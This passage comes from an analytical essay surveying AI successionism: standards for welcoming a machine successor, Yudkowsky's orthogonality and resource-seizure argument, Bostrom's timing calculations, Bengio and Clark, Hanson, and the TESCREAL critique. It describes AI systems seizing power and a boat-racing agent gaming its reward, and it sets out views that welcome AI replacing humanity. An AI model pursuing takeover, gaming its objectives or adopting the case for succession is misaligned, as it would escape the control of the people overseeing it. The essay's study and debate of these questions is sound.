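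When Brad Carson argued for keeping AI as a tool, Faggella, the host, replied that most of the room disagreed, but this was a guess, made without a vote. Some guests may have come out of curiosity, and attending doesn't show what a person believes, let alone what their employer believes. The rule on names makes the guests' views harder to establish, because readers cannot ask the AI researcher what he meant or learn how senior he was. But the rule may also have made the conversation franker than it would have been at a public event.

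### Four versions of successionism

The conversation on the balcony shows that the word "successionist" covers a wide range of views. Successionists disagree mainly about which successors people should welcome. Some would accept any successor, some only a conscious one, some only one that shares certain human values, and some only one that humanity has chosen. The table shows how each standard applies to five imaginary successors.

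| Successor | Any will do | Must be conscious | Must share some human values | Must be humanity's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unconscious paperclip maximizer seizes power | Accept | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Conscious machines that enjoy only counting seize power | Accept | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Conscious machines that value friendship and beauty seize power | Accept | Accept | Accept | Reject |
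| The same machines take power after humanity agrees | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Humanity agrees to unconscious machines that it wrongly believes are conscious | Accept | Reject | Depends on the machines' aims | Accept, unless the mistake makes the choice invalid |

Hardly anyone defends the first standard without qualification. The researcher on the balcony came close, but even he justified his view by saying that AI had inherited something from human writing. In Singapore, Sutton called the arrival of superintelligent AI an "unalloyed good", which sounds like unconditional approval. Three months later he told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly. That position requires a way to tell good successions from bad ones, and Sutton's hope for voluntary change moves him towards the fourth standard.

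Martin Rees, the British astronomer and former president of the Royal Society, is an example of the second. His episode of Faggella's podcast is called *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*. In Faggella's summary, Rees would find it less tragic to lose the human species than to waste the chance of a far more diverse future. But consciousness alone is a weak requirement. A civilisation of conscious machines in constant pain would meet it, and nobody would want that. Requiring the experiences to be good as well begins to specify values.

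The third standard has support among people who work on AI safety. An essay in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that people should worry mainly about the wrong kind of handoff and that the future to aim for "is a kind of handoff". The episode titles of The Trajectory suggest other variants, such as Scott Aaronson's AGI that "evolves our values without replacing them". The title of the episode with Joe Carlsmith, who has written widely on AI and ethics, suggests that the successor is a whole society: *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”*. People who hold this version must say which values count, because a machine that valued knowledge but not kindness would share some human values and might still be a terrible successor. They must also say whether the values have to stay fixed, since human values have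 changed a great deal in the past thousand years and few people would want to return to the old ones.

The fourth standard protects people who would rather not be succeeded, but it is hard to apply. Sutton himself points out that no government or organisation speaks for humanity. A majority vote could end a way of life that the rest want to keep, and requiring everyone to agree would let one person block succession for ever. Leaving the choice to each individual doesn't solve the problem either, because once enough people have freely handed their affairs over to machines, the others will have to live in a world that the machines run.

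## The view that AI must be made safe so that a vast future can follow

The first people to work on making superintelligence safe came from the same circles as those who wanted it soon. In the 1990s Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom both wrote to the Extropians' mailing list, and in 1998 Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association. Both men still hoped for a future among the stars, but they came to think that rushing to build superintelligence was the most likely way to lose it.

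### Yudkowsky's change of mind

In 1996, at the age of seventeen, Yudkowsky posted an essay called "Staring into the Singularity", which declared that reaching the singularity as fast as possible was the interim meaning of life. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008) he reconstructed the argument he was using a year later, warning that he did not trust his memory of it. It went roughly like this:

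1. Perhaps life has no meaning. In that case no outcome is better than any other, so this possibility has no bearing on what to do.
2. If life does have a meaning, philosophers have failed to find it in 2,500 years, so people need a superintelligence to find it for them.
3. A superintelligence that knew what was right would do it.
4. People should therefore build one. If it wiped out humanity, that would have been the right thing to do.

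Ginevra Davis's "cosmic alignment" relies on something like the second step. The third step is the weakest, because Yudkowsky had assumed that a proof of what is right would motivate any mind that understood it. The first step is also flawed, since people can want things even if the universe has no purpose.

Yudkowsky was the first to notice the flaw in his earlier argument. *That Tiny Note of Discord* dates his doubt to 2000, when Brian Atkins was funding the Singularity Institute, which existed to build a superintelligence. Yudkowsky realized that Atkins would probably prefer not to die even if life were meaningless. He thought the flaw was small and set out to fix it by giving the machine a fallback morality. But to write one, he had to work out what would make a machine do one thing rather than another, a question he hadn't needed to answer in his earlier argument.

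He found his answer a couple of years later while plotting a science fiction story. As he recalls in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, the story involved a physical effect that forced a particular outcome to happen. The effect had no mind, yet it squeezed the future into a narrow range, just as human planning and natural selection do. The reasoning that he and others built on this idea has five steps:

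1. Intelligence is the power to steer the world towards some outcomes and away from others.
2. A system that steers needs a model, which predicts where each action leads, and a ranking of the possible outcomes.
3. A better model makes the system better at getting what it ranks highly, but leaves the ranking as it was.
4. A very intelligent system could therefore have almost any ranking, including one that puts paperclips first. Bostrom later named this the orthogonality thesis.
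5. More matter and energy help with nearly every goal. Unless the ranking gives human lives a high place, the system will take what people need to live.

Yudkowsky later concluded that his 1997 design would have killed everyone for nothing. It would have filled the reachable universe with general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

The first four steps make a strong case about which minds are possible. Someone who believes in objective moral truth can still reject the third step by arguing that a clever enough mind would see that cruelty is wrong and stop. But a good con artist understands very well what his victims care about and still cheats them.

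The conclusion that AI would kill everyone by default requires a claim beyond these steps, that engineers cannot reliably give a machine a good ranking. Training on human writing surely helps them somewhat, but Yudkowsky thinks it is nowhere near enough. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and his colleague Nate Soares called for a worldwide ban on advanced AI.

In 2008, two years before he co-founded DeepMind, Shane Legg argued in the comments on Yudkowsky's *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that making AI safe would take longer than building the first AGI, so a group that insisted on solving safety first would lose the race and have no effect. Another commenter replied that there is no point in winning the race if the machine destroys you. Yudkowsky said that getting the machine to do the right thing was the whole design problem, so safety was not a separate part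 to add later. People who fear AI still often give a version of Legg's objection as their reason for founding AI companies.

### "Astronomical Waste"

Yudkowsky's argument concerns how likely a catastrophe is. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, considered how much a catastrophe would cost, and he began with what looks like an overwhelming case for speed. Stars are pouring out energy that nobody uses, and an advanced civilisation could run minds on it. His estimate covers only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own:

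- It contains about 10¹³ stars.
- A planet-sized computer powered by one star could do about 10⁴² operations a second.
- A human brain does about 10¹⁷ operations a second, or fewer.

Multiplying the first two figures and dividing by the third gives 10³⁸ minds running at once. If each life lasts a century, every century of delay loses 10³⁸ potential lives. That is about 3 × 10²⁸ a second, which Bostrom rounds to 10²⁹. For readers who doubt that computers can host minds, he also calculates the loss for biological humans. With ten billion people around each star, it is more than ten trillion lives a second.

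Bostrom then turned the argument round. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades costs only a tiny fraction of the total, whereas extinction costs all of it. Suppose that p is the chance that humanity survives to settle the stars, T is how long the settled future could last, and d is the delay. The expected number of lives is then proportional to

**p × (T − d)**

If the future would last a billion years, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth a delay of at least ten million years, or nearly twenty million if the chance was initially 50 percent. By the same calculation, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by about one part in a billion. Bostrom concluded that utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, should make reducing existential risk their first priority. By existential risk he means the risk that intelligent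 life from Earth dies out or permanently loses most of its potential.

The number of lives per second multiplies both sides of this trade-off and cancels, so the case for safety over speed is the same for digital minds and biological people. The huge totals matter when people compare existential risk with other causes. Even on the biological estimate, a billion years of settlement would hold about 10³⁰ lives, so cutting the risk by one part in a billion would save an expected 10²¹ lives, far more than the number of people now alive. Some people take this as a reason to work only on existential risk. Others suspect that the reasoning is flawed if a minute change in a guessed probability can outweigh every living person.

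Bostrom's trade-off does depend on several other assumptions:

- **The distant future counts as much as the present.** Bostrom says some discounting would not change his conclusion, but it cannot be much. If the value of a life falls by 1 per cent with each year that it lies in the future, a percentage point of risk is worth about one year of delay instead of ten million.
- **Waiting is otherwise safe.** If war or engineered diseases could destroy civilisation in the meantime, a delay adds to the risk as well. The young Yudkowsky was in a hurry partly because he expected new weapons to arrive first.
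- **Possible people count.** The sum treats a happy person who never comes to exist as a loss. Many people think that morality is about making people happy, with no duty to make happy people.

Bostrom wrote that if only actual people matter, extinction would take about forty years of life from each of the six billion people then alive. That would be a terrible disaster, but one comparable in scale to poverty and disease. Someone with this view also has more reason to develop new technology quickly, since it might arrive in time to save people now living from old age.

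The essay became one of the founding texts of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century at one in ten, higher than for any other danger he considered. According to the reference article *Astronomical waste*, Bostrom coined the phrase in his title to describe a future that is delayed, but longtermists mostly use it to describe one that fails.

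Bostrom defines existential risk in terms of threats to intelligent life that began on Earth, whether or not that life stays human. Some critics therefore say that longtermists and successionists share a goal.

### When to build superintelligence

More than twenty years later, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) worked out what follows if only people now alive count. Because about 170,000 people die every day, he compares developing AI to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

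His simplest sum compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person has about forty years left. Suppose that superintelligence cured ageing, so that everyone had the death rate of a healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country, which is around 0.07 per cent a year. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy whenever

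**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40**

This holds for any x below about 97 per cent. Few people would take such a gamble, and Bostrom concedes that most would refuse even a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. Later in the paper he accounts for this reluctance, which makes the best launch date somewhat later.

A more useful sum includes the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. Let p₀ be the risk of extinction from launching today, r the rate at which safety work reduces it, m₀ the present yearly death rate (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The number of years to wait is

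**t = (1/r) × ln [ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]**

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. If the risk today is 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year (so r is about 0.105), the formula gives a wait of a little over nine years. By then the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent, and for people now alive, the danger of dying during another year's wait cancels out the gain in safety.

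With the same risk, the same rate of progress and no other dangers, the reasoning in "Astronomical Waste" implies waiting about 170 years, until the chance of extinction is around one in a hundred million. This is so far from the other answer because "Astronomical Waste" counts people who do not exist yet.

In later models, Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system. He therefore favours moving quickly until then and pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also lists ways a badly managed pause could backfire, for instance by driving research into secret military programmes. The best timing depends heavily on medicine. He writes that if doctors were about to slow age-related decline by 90 per cent without AGI, waiting fifty years would do less harm than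 waiting ten does now.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summed up Bostrom's paper more bluntly in a headline in his newsletter, *Import AI 445* (2026), saying that superintelligence could save lives, "so we should go for it". The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper in much the same way, as an argument for accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and would like to reach 65, so he objects as one of the existing people whose interests Bostrom set out to serve.

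Bostrom claims less than either reader suggests. He writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and in a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he says that it leaves out other important factors. He had planned to analyse what timing would be best for future generations, but put this off because the paper was already long. The paper therefore does not withdraw his 2003 argument, but it shows that people who want to slow AI down for decades need either to take future generations into account or to expect very high risks.

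### Bengio and Clark

Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on the neural networks behind modern AI, so he belongs to the same scientific elite as Richard Sutton. Garrison Lovely interviewed him for a magazine article that opened with Sutton and Larry Page. *My Cover Story in Jacobin* quotes a 2015 talk in which Sutton imagined AI killing everyone and asked whether it was so bad that humans were not the final form of intelligent life.

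In "Reasoning through Arguments Against Taking AI Safety Seriously" (July 2024), Bengio wrote that companies are racing towards AGI although nobody knows how to make it behave morally, or even as its developers intend. If he is right, Page had no basis for his near certainty that digital life would turn out well, and Sutton's question comes too early because nobody can yet choose what kind of mind would come after humans. Bengio had also warned in May 2023 that a person who wanted humanity gone could simply give a powerful AI that goal.

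This argument is about what we don't know, so it doesn't refute the moral claim that a good successor would be welcome. Dan Faggella accepts both the argument and the claim. But the argument does count against building a successor now, whether or not one accepts the moral claim.

In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build what he calls Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict but have no goals of its own, including any goal of replacing people. The plan's weak point is that customers want AI that acts for them, and a programmer could turn a good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would achieve a goal and then carrying out the answer.

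Clark, who builds AI for a living, gave a speech at a conference in Berkeley in October 2025 and published it in full in *Import AI 431* (Clark, 2025). He described himself as "a true technology optimist" but also as "deeply afraid" of AI. By optimism he mainly meant that he expects AI to become extremely capable soon, whereas Marc Andreessen's optimism is about benefits. Clark was also hopeful, though not certain, that AI could be aligned.

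His fear had two main sources. The first was that engineers grow these systems more than they design them, and cannot fully predict what they will do. He recalled a boat-racing video game that he and Dario Amodei wrote about in 2016, when both worked at OpenAI. They had trained an AI to score points, and instead of finishing the race it drove in circles, hitting the same targets and setting itself on fire. The example fits Yudkowsky's argument, because the system was good at pursuing its goal but its designers had chosen the goal badly. They could see the fault at once and correct it, but a system that hid such a fault or was too powerful to correct would be dangerous.

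The second source of Clark's worry was that AI had begun to help write the software for later AI. He said it did not yet think independently about how it would like its successors to be, but he could not rule out that it eventually would. He told the audience that his worry did not depend on whether machines are conscious.

Clark wanted developers to listen to the public and to publish more about the risks and effects of their systems, and he told the public to demand this. He did not call for a halt. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, replied that Anthropic was spreading fear to win regulations that would suit it. The suspicion is reasonable, since a company can profit from rules that burden its rivals. But Anthropic's motive doesn't affect whether the boat story is a fair warning, and many people with nothing to sell share the fear. Clark has a harder time explaining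 why someone so afraid should go on building AI. The usual answer is Legg's point about the race, but each company that acts on it speeds up the race.

### What this camp wants for humans

People who believe superintelligence must be safe disagree about the purpose of that safety. Some want humans to keep control permanently. Bengio's Scientist AI would suit them, because a machine without goals can remain a tool for as long as people want.

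In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. He called this "coherent extrapolated volition". In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), he wrote that people are happier when they steer their own lives, and he imagined a superintelligence that would set better rules for the world, then fade into the background and leave people to run their own affairs.

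Ord wants humanity to first reduce the risks it faces and then spend a long time, perhaps centuries, reflecting on what kind of future would be best. It would do nothing irreversible, such as changing human nature, until it had finished. Postponing the choice appeals to people who can't agree now, but someone would have to prevent irreversible changes during the reflection, and whoever could do that would hold enormous power.

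In *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future*, Soares and Bensinger (2022) look forward to a future that people today would hardly recognise. Soares wants to befriend sentient machines with unfamiliar desires and thinks that people should become new sorts of minds themselves. He considers it a terrible mistake to give up superintelligence permanently, partly because aliens might one day overpower a humanity that had done so. He gives humanity a 20 per cent chance of keeping control of its part of the universe without superintelligence, though he calls such numbers off-the-cuff, and there is no confirmed evidence that aliens exist. His view explains how someone can want a worldwide ban on AI and still want AI to fill the galaxy eventually. According to Bostrom, Soares and Yudkowsky seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay.

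### Hanson's objection about descendants

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that people who worry about a machine's values are applying a standard that nobody applies to children. In essays such as "Most AI Fear Is Future Fear" (2023), he argues that human values would keep changing without AI, as they always have, and that people today would probably be appalled by their descendants a few thousand years from now. No generation has controlled what later ones cared about. Hanson regards AI systems as descendants too, and sees the special fear of them as a prejudice against minds that seem foreign.

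Hanson had debated AI with Yudkowsky years earlier, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI might improve itself so fast that it overtook everyone else. Hanson expected many systems to advance together over a longer period. If Hanson is right, people and AI systems could live under common laws, as strangers with different values do now, whereas in Yudkowsky's scenario one machine's values would determine the outcome for everyone.

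Soares and Bensinger offer the best reply to Hanson, because they accept most of what he says. Soares hopes that his descendants will have values that astonish him. He worries that present methods would instead produce a machine with nothing of value in it, which would turn the reachable universe into a wasteland. Human children who rebel against everything they were taught still inherit the same general brain design as their parents, but machine "mind children" like Moravec's would not.

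How values change matters as well. Someone who changes their mind after years of argument and experience usually thinks they have learned something, but nobody would say that of a person whose opinions changed because of a stroke. Much of the change in human values has come from argument and experience, though conquest, propaganda and accident have also played a large part. A machine that ended up with odd goals because of a training mistake would be much closer to the stroke patient.

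Hanson's objection succeeds against anyone who insists that the far future must share today's values, since ordinary human history would fail that test. It is much weaker against people who ask only that whatever comes next should care about something worthwhile. But this reply becomes weaker over thousands of years, because genetic engineering could alter the brain design that human children now share, and descendants could then drift as far from present people as any machine.

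## The view that all these beliefs form one ideology or a religion

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres think accelerationists, transhumanists and people who warn of extinction all belong to one movement. In their view, its members hope for the same future and disagree mainly about how dangerous it will be to reach it. Gebru and Torres think the connections between these people matter more than their disagreements. For example, Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom disagree about a great deal, but all three wrote to the Extropians' mailing list in the 1990s.

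Gebru and Torres made this case in "The TESCREAL Bundle", which the journal First Monday published in April 2024. Gebru runs DAIR, a research institute she founded after leaving Google. She says Google fired her over her concerns about language models. Torres was a longtermist for years before turning against the movement.

### Seven movements

The acronym began as an abbreviation. At a 2023 event, transcribed in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence*, Torres recalled that the draft kept having to list every movement to which each influential person belonged. The letters stand for:

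- Transhumanism, which Torres calls the backbone of the bundle.
- Extropianism, the first organised form of modern transhumanism.
- Singularitarianism, which puts the singularity at the centre and usually expects it to come through an intelligence explosion.
- Cosmism, in the modern version of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, which adds the settlement of space and even the re-engineering of space and time.
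- Rationalism, a community that Yudkowsky founded to help people reason better.
- Effective altruism, which tries to do for morality what rationalists try to do for reasoning.
- Longtermism, which combines themes from the others into one account of what the future should be.

Gebru and Torres trace all seven to eugenics, the attempt to improve the human stock by controlling who has children. Darwin's cousin Francis Galton founded it in Victorian England, and in the twentieth century American states sterilised more than 60,000 people in its name, about a third of them in California. Some British eugenicists, including Julian Huxley, wanted to go beyond the best possible human to something better than human. Genetic engineering later made it seem possible to change people within a single generation, which Gebru and Torres call the second wave of eugenics.

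Modern transhumanists answer that they would leave enhancement to individuals and parents, without coercion. Torres doubts that the choice would stay free in practice. This worry is reasonable, because parents might feel they had little choice once most of their child's classmates were enhanced. But social pressure is very different from surgery forced by the state, and societies can limit it, for example through bans or free access for everyone.

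Gebru and Torres quote leading figures to show that old prejudices survived along with the old ideas. The most damaging example is a 1996 email to the Extropians' list in which Bostrom wrote that black people were more stupid than white people, and used a racial slur. He apologised in January 2023 and called the email disgusting. In a 2002 paper he also listed "dysgenic" pressures, the old eugenicist worry that less intelligent people have more children, among possible existential risks, though he thought other developments would make this irrelevant first. At the Truthdig event, Torres added that several leading longtermists had cited Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*, with approval. These examples are good evidence about some prominent people, but they can't show how common such attitudes are among thousands of members.

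The beliefs' descent from eugenics proves less by itself. Galton and his successors also developed much of modern statistics, partly to serve eugenics, but people don't reject correlation coefficients for that reason. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page about the paper, recommends an article on this history. Critics can still use the ancestry to look for inherited faults, such as an excessive faith in IQ. According to Data & Society, an independent research institute, Anita Say Chan's 2025 book *Predatory Data* connects past eugenicists to today's technology companies through their methods of collecting data and making predictions about people.

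*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) reports that some researchers in AI ethics use this history to question whether alignment research is legitimate. But a powerful AI system that engineers cannot control will be dangerous regardless of what Julian Huxley believed.

The links between people are easier to document. Torres's usual example is Bostrom, a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement, helped found longtermism and ran an Oxford institute that for many years shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Money also connects the movements. Musk and Peter Thiel were early investors in DeepMind. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist later imprisoned for fraud, put hundreds of millions of dollars into Anthropic. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Jaiswal (2025) names eight current and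 former billionaires who have together contributed tens of billions of dollars to the bundle.

However, these donors paid for opposing things. DAIR's page includes Vitalik Buterin's $665 million gift to the Future of Life Institute, which organised an open letter in March 2023 asking AI companies to pause their largest projects. Gebru suspects that the alarm is part of a cycle in which the same people warn of an apocalypse and then start a company to prevent it. She said at the Truthdig event that Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company the next day. He had actually registered xAI about two weeks before the letter appeared and announced it in July, which fits her suspicion even better. But this explains only Musk's signature, and most of the signatories had no AI company to promote.

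Gebru and Torres's remaining reason for grouping these beliefs is that they share a utopia. Torres says that accelerationists and "doomers" both want people to become digital, live forever and settle space, and that they differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone first. This describes Yudkowsky and Nate Soares fairly well, since they want to ban advanced AI now but still hope that strange new minds will one day fill the galaxy. It doesn't fit Yoshua Bengio, who wants AI with no goals of its own. Gebru acknowledged at the event that Bengio had not belonged to the bundle, and could not explain why he had come to share its fears.

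### Replies to the grouping

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* (2024), an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Ozy Brennan accepts that the acronym identifies something real. Brennan compares it to a name for what Republicans and Democrats share, which would help a medieval peasant visiting America, who would notice that both parties believe in voting, free speech and equality before the law. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will do much to determine the future, and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. People who don't share these assumptions can find the two men's argument baffling.

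Brennan objects that Torres treats the background assumptions of a debate as the beliefs of everyone who takes part in it. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman, and many people who work on AI have never heard of these movements. The peasant's new term wouldn't help him predict how any American would vote. Similarly, for most questions about AI policy, the differences between Yudkowsky and Andreessen matter far more than what they share.

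James Hughes, who runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the researcher Eli Sennesh attacked the acronym from the left in 2023. In "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL", they called it an excuse for "lazy scholarship and bad arguments", because it lets critics treat a complicated set of ideas as a single thing and condemn it. They want a left-wing futurism that would correct the flaws in these philosophies and offer a vision of liberation. They returned to the subject in *Are We Living in Fast Times* (2025), an episode of the podcast Bungacast that also covered the limits of "bourgeois futurism". Hughes is a transhumanist himself, and his politics are hard to reconcile with the view that transhumanism is a creed for billionaires. But he and Sennesh go too far in treating the critics' case as a kind of conspiracy theory. The donations, conferences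 and friendships that Gebru and Torres describe are mostly public, and people can belong to the same network without plotting together.

Some of the people in question have accepted the label. Torres (2023), in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, notes that for a while Andreessen's Twitter profile described him as a "TESCREAList". He may have been joking, and later that year he put "existential risk" on his list of enemies. In October 2026 Torres used a looser definition, writing that TESCREAL is just a name for the dominant worldview in Silicon Valley and that a TESCREAList is anyone who accepts it. This definition avoids the objection that the seven movements differ, but it also makes the claim that TESCREALism dominates Silicon Valley true by definition. Researchers would still have to find out how many people there believe in a posthuman future.

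Torres also thinks the ideology could become violent. They say they left longtermism partly because they had read about utopian movements that turned violent. Many of these movements combined a vision of paradise with the belief that the ends justify the means. If the end is a paradise for 10⁵⁸ future people, an estimate Torres cites, almost any means might seem justified. Brennan replies that longtermists mostly regard such conclusions as paradoxes to be solved, and talk of "getting off the crazy train" before an argument leads them to do something terrible. In practice, Brennan says, they raise money, talk to governments and give career advice, as other movements do.

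Later evidence points to more violence than Brennan's essay suggests. American prosecutors have charged several people linked to the Zizians, a tiny offshoot of the rationalists, over killings in California and Vermont. Other rationalists had publicly warned against the group years earlier, so the case shows that people on the fringe of the movement can become dangerous but provides little evidence about its ordinary members.

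Brennan also argues that Torres and longtermists disagree about facts rather than philosophy. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone within thirty years will worry about AI, and someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change, so "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". This is mostly right about which danger to work on, but wrong about how much to sacrifice. In Brennan's own example, if climate change has a one in a thousand chance of causing human extinction, as Toby Ord estimates, longtermists should seriously consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes, while everyone else should perhaps do only a bit more than now. In Bostrom's calculations, the best delay for the same AI risk is about nine years or about 170, depending on whether future people count.

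Finally, Brennan questions Torres's call to slow or completely halt technological innovation and to end economic growth. Brennan points out that for most of history only half of all children lived to the age of fifteen, and asks what would happen to premature babies in a society that stopped trying to control nature. This is a fair question about Torres's alternative, but it doesn't show that Torres is wrong about the dangers of the ideology. Torres also says they care about future generations and worry about how climate change and nuclear waste will affect them. Torres rejects only the supposed duty to create as many future people as possible.

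### AGI as an engineering goal

Gebru and Torres also argue that AGI can't be adequately tested for safety, whatever the ideology of the people building it. Engineers test whether a product does its job safely, but AGI has no particular job. OpenAI's charter, as quoted in Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". No finite set of tests could cover most work. They therefore call such systems "unscoped and thus unsafe", and want researchers to build systems with well-defined uses.

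Ordinary computers are an obvious counterexample. Nobody tests a laptop for every possible use, but a hospital can test the software it runs on one. General AI could also be tested separately for each important use. But a laptop's abilities come from programs that people wrote for known purposes, whereas a large AI model picks up abilities in training that its makers did not specify. Developers can look for particular dangers, such as help with making weapons, but failing to find one doesn't prove it is absent. So the argument is strongest for systems that act on their own, because nobody can list everything they might do, and weaker for a general system that only offers suggestions to a doctor who will check them.

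A narrow purpose doesn't make a system safe either. Face recognition programs have a well-defined use, but Gebru herself points out that they have led to false accusations. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) also calls for more specific goals, but for broader reasons. It presents AGI as a poor guide for science and raises the question of who chooses what the field works on.

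Jaiswal writes that Gebru and Torres also argue that the race to AGI uses enormous resources and lets companies present themselves as guardians of humanity while they harm people now. At the Truthdig event, Gebru gave the example of Kenyan workers who filtered ChatGPT's disturbing outputs. One of them said that after five months he had lost his family because of his mental state. Concern about extinction can distract from such harm. But a company with no interest in the far future would still have a financial reason to use cheap labour, so the harm is not good evidence that an ideology caused it.

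### Torres's two-step argument

In October 2026, after Sigal Samuel and Olle Häggström both wrote about "AI successionism", Torres warned that the term makes readers believe only successionists threaten humanity. Successionists would release AI that displaces humans, whereas people who want to merge with machines would turn humans into something else. Torres calls both views "pro-extinctionism" and expects their supporters to argue in public about which kind is best.

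On Torres's account, pro-extinctionism has two steps: create or become a posthuman species, and then replace humanity with it. People who accept only the creation of posthumans hold the "coexistence view", because they expect biological humans to live on beside them. Torres thinks that this is not a realistic option, for the following reasons:

1. Posthumans would run the world, because that is the purpose of creating them.
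2. Humans would then be useless in science, technology, politics and the economy.
3. Humans would still use up resources that posthumans could put to what they consider better use.
4. Posthumans would therefore have no reason to keep humans, who would soon die out.

The last step of Torres's argument also assumes that posthumans would keep only what is useful to them. People don't generally behave like that. They look after parents with dementia and pay to protect rare orchids. The number of horses in America collapsed when machines took over their work, as Torres's argument would predict, but it has roughly doubled since 1960 because people enjoy riding them. There are still far fewer horses than before the machines, however, and they live on terms set by people.

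Posthumans would also give up very little, relative to what they had, by sparing humans. The Earth receives less than one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so a civilisation that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, as Torres describes, could leave a gap for the Earth and still collect nearly all of the light. But posthumans who wanted as many happy minds as possible would consider it an appalling waste to keep the Earth as it is. On the figures in Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste", the Earth's share of sunlight could power about four quadrillion digital minds, compared with the eight billion humans now living.

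So the inference from uselessness to extinction holds for posthumans who maximise a total, but not for those who are fond of people or keep promises. Torres could answer that today's transhumanists are likely to pass on the wrong values. The history of eugenics is relevant here as a warning about people who rank lives by intelligence. Torres quotes Yudkowsky as once asking, "are we, like, kind of too sad in some ways", and reads the question as giving an ethical reason for getting rid of humans. But asking this does not amount to planning to get rid of humans, and in 2008 Yudkowsky hoped for a superintelligence that would leave people to run their own affairs.

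Torres's argument is stronger over long periods. Humans in such a world could not enforce any agreement, so their survival would depend on goodwill that might not last. If there were a 1 per cent chance in each century that posthumans would turn against them, humans would have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years and almost none of lasting 100,000. That is much longer than the "brief moment" Torres predicts, but people who favour coexistence should explain what would keep the risk lower.

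Torres's own terms don't support calling everyone who wants posthumans a pro-extinctionist. Torres counts Altman and Amodei as pro-extinctionists, while conceding that Amodei would probably never say in public that humans should die out. A person who hasn't endorsed replacement holds, at most, the coexistence view. Torres may be right that coexistence would end in extinction, but someone can support it without wanting that outcome.

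### The religious reading

Torres has also called TESCREALism a secular religion, invented by atheists who missed the hope and purpose that religion used to provide. The historian David Noble made a broader argument in *The Religion of Technology* (1997). He traced the Western enthusiasm for invention to medieval Christians who thought the practical arts could help people recover the perfection that Adam lost. He thought later engineers inherited this hope even though they no longer spoke of Adam, and that the builders of AI were hoping to free an immortal mind from the body. Noble thought such dreams led engineers to neglect ordinary human needs.

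In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared popular books by Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. The ancient writers felt out of place in a corrupt world and expected God to replace it soon with a perfect one, in which the faithful would have glorious new bodies. Geraci found the same pattern in Moravec and Kurzweil, who wanted to escape the limits of the body into a world of machine minds and believed that evolution, rather than God, guaranteed this would happen. He also argued that popular books like theirs helped win prestige and money for robotics.

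Comparing these beliefs to a religion explains some things that a purely technical account leaves out. Forecasts of computing power give no reason to expect the dead to come back, yet Nikolai Fedorov called resurrecting them humanity's common task, and Kurzweil has said he hopes to recreate his late father with AI. The comparison also helps explain why people remain attached to a promise after its date has moved. Gebru adds that this religion suits billionaires because it calls on them to save humanity but never to give up their fortunes. Her argument fits Andreessen's manifesto well, but it fits Bankman-Fried less well because he belonged to a movement that asks rich people to give away most of their money.

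The comparison with religion works much less well for people who think AI will probably be a disaster. In Geraci's pattern, something guarantees a happy ending. Bengio and Yudkowsky see no such guarantee, and Yudkowsky gave up his early faith in the singularity when he found a flaw in his own argument. Gebru used the religious reading to explain Bengio's change of mind, wondering whether scientists like him want to feel important. Even if they do, Bengio has published his reasons, and his feelings don't affect whether he is right that nobody knows how to make AI behave as intended. A prediction can sound like the Book of Revelation and still describe a real danger, as predictions of nuclear war do.

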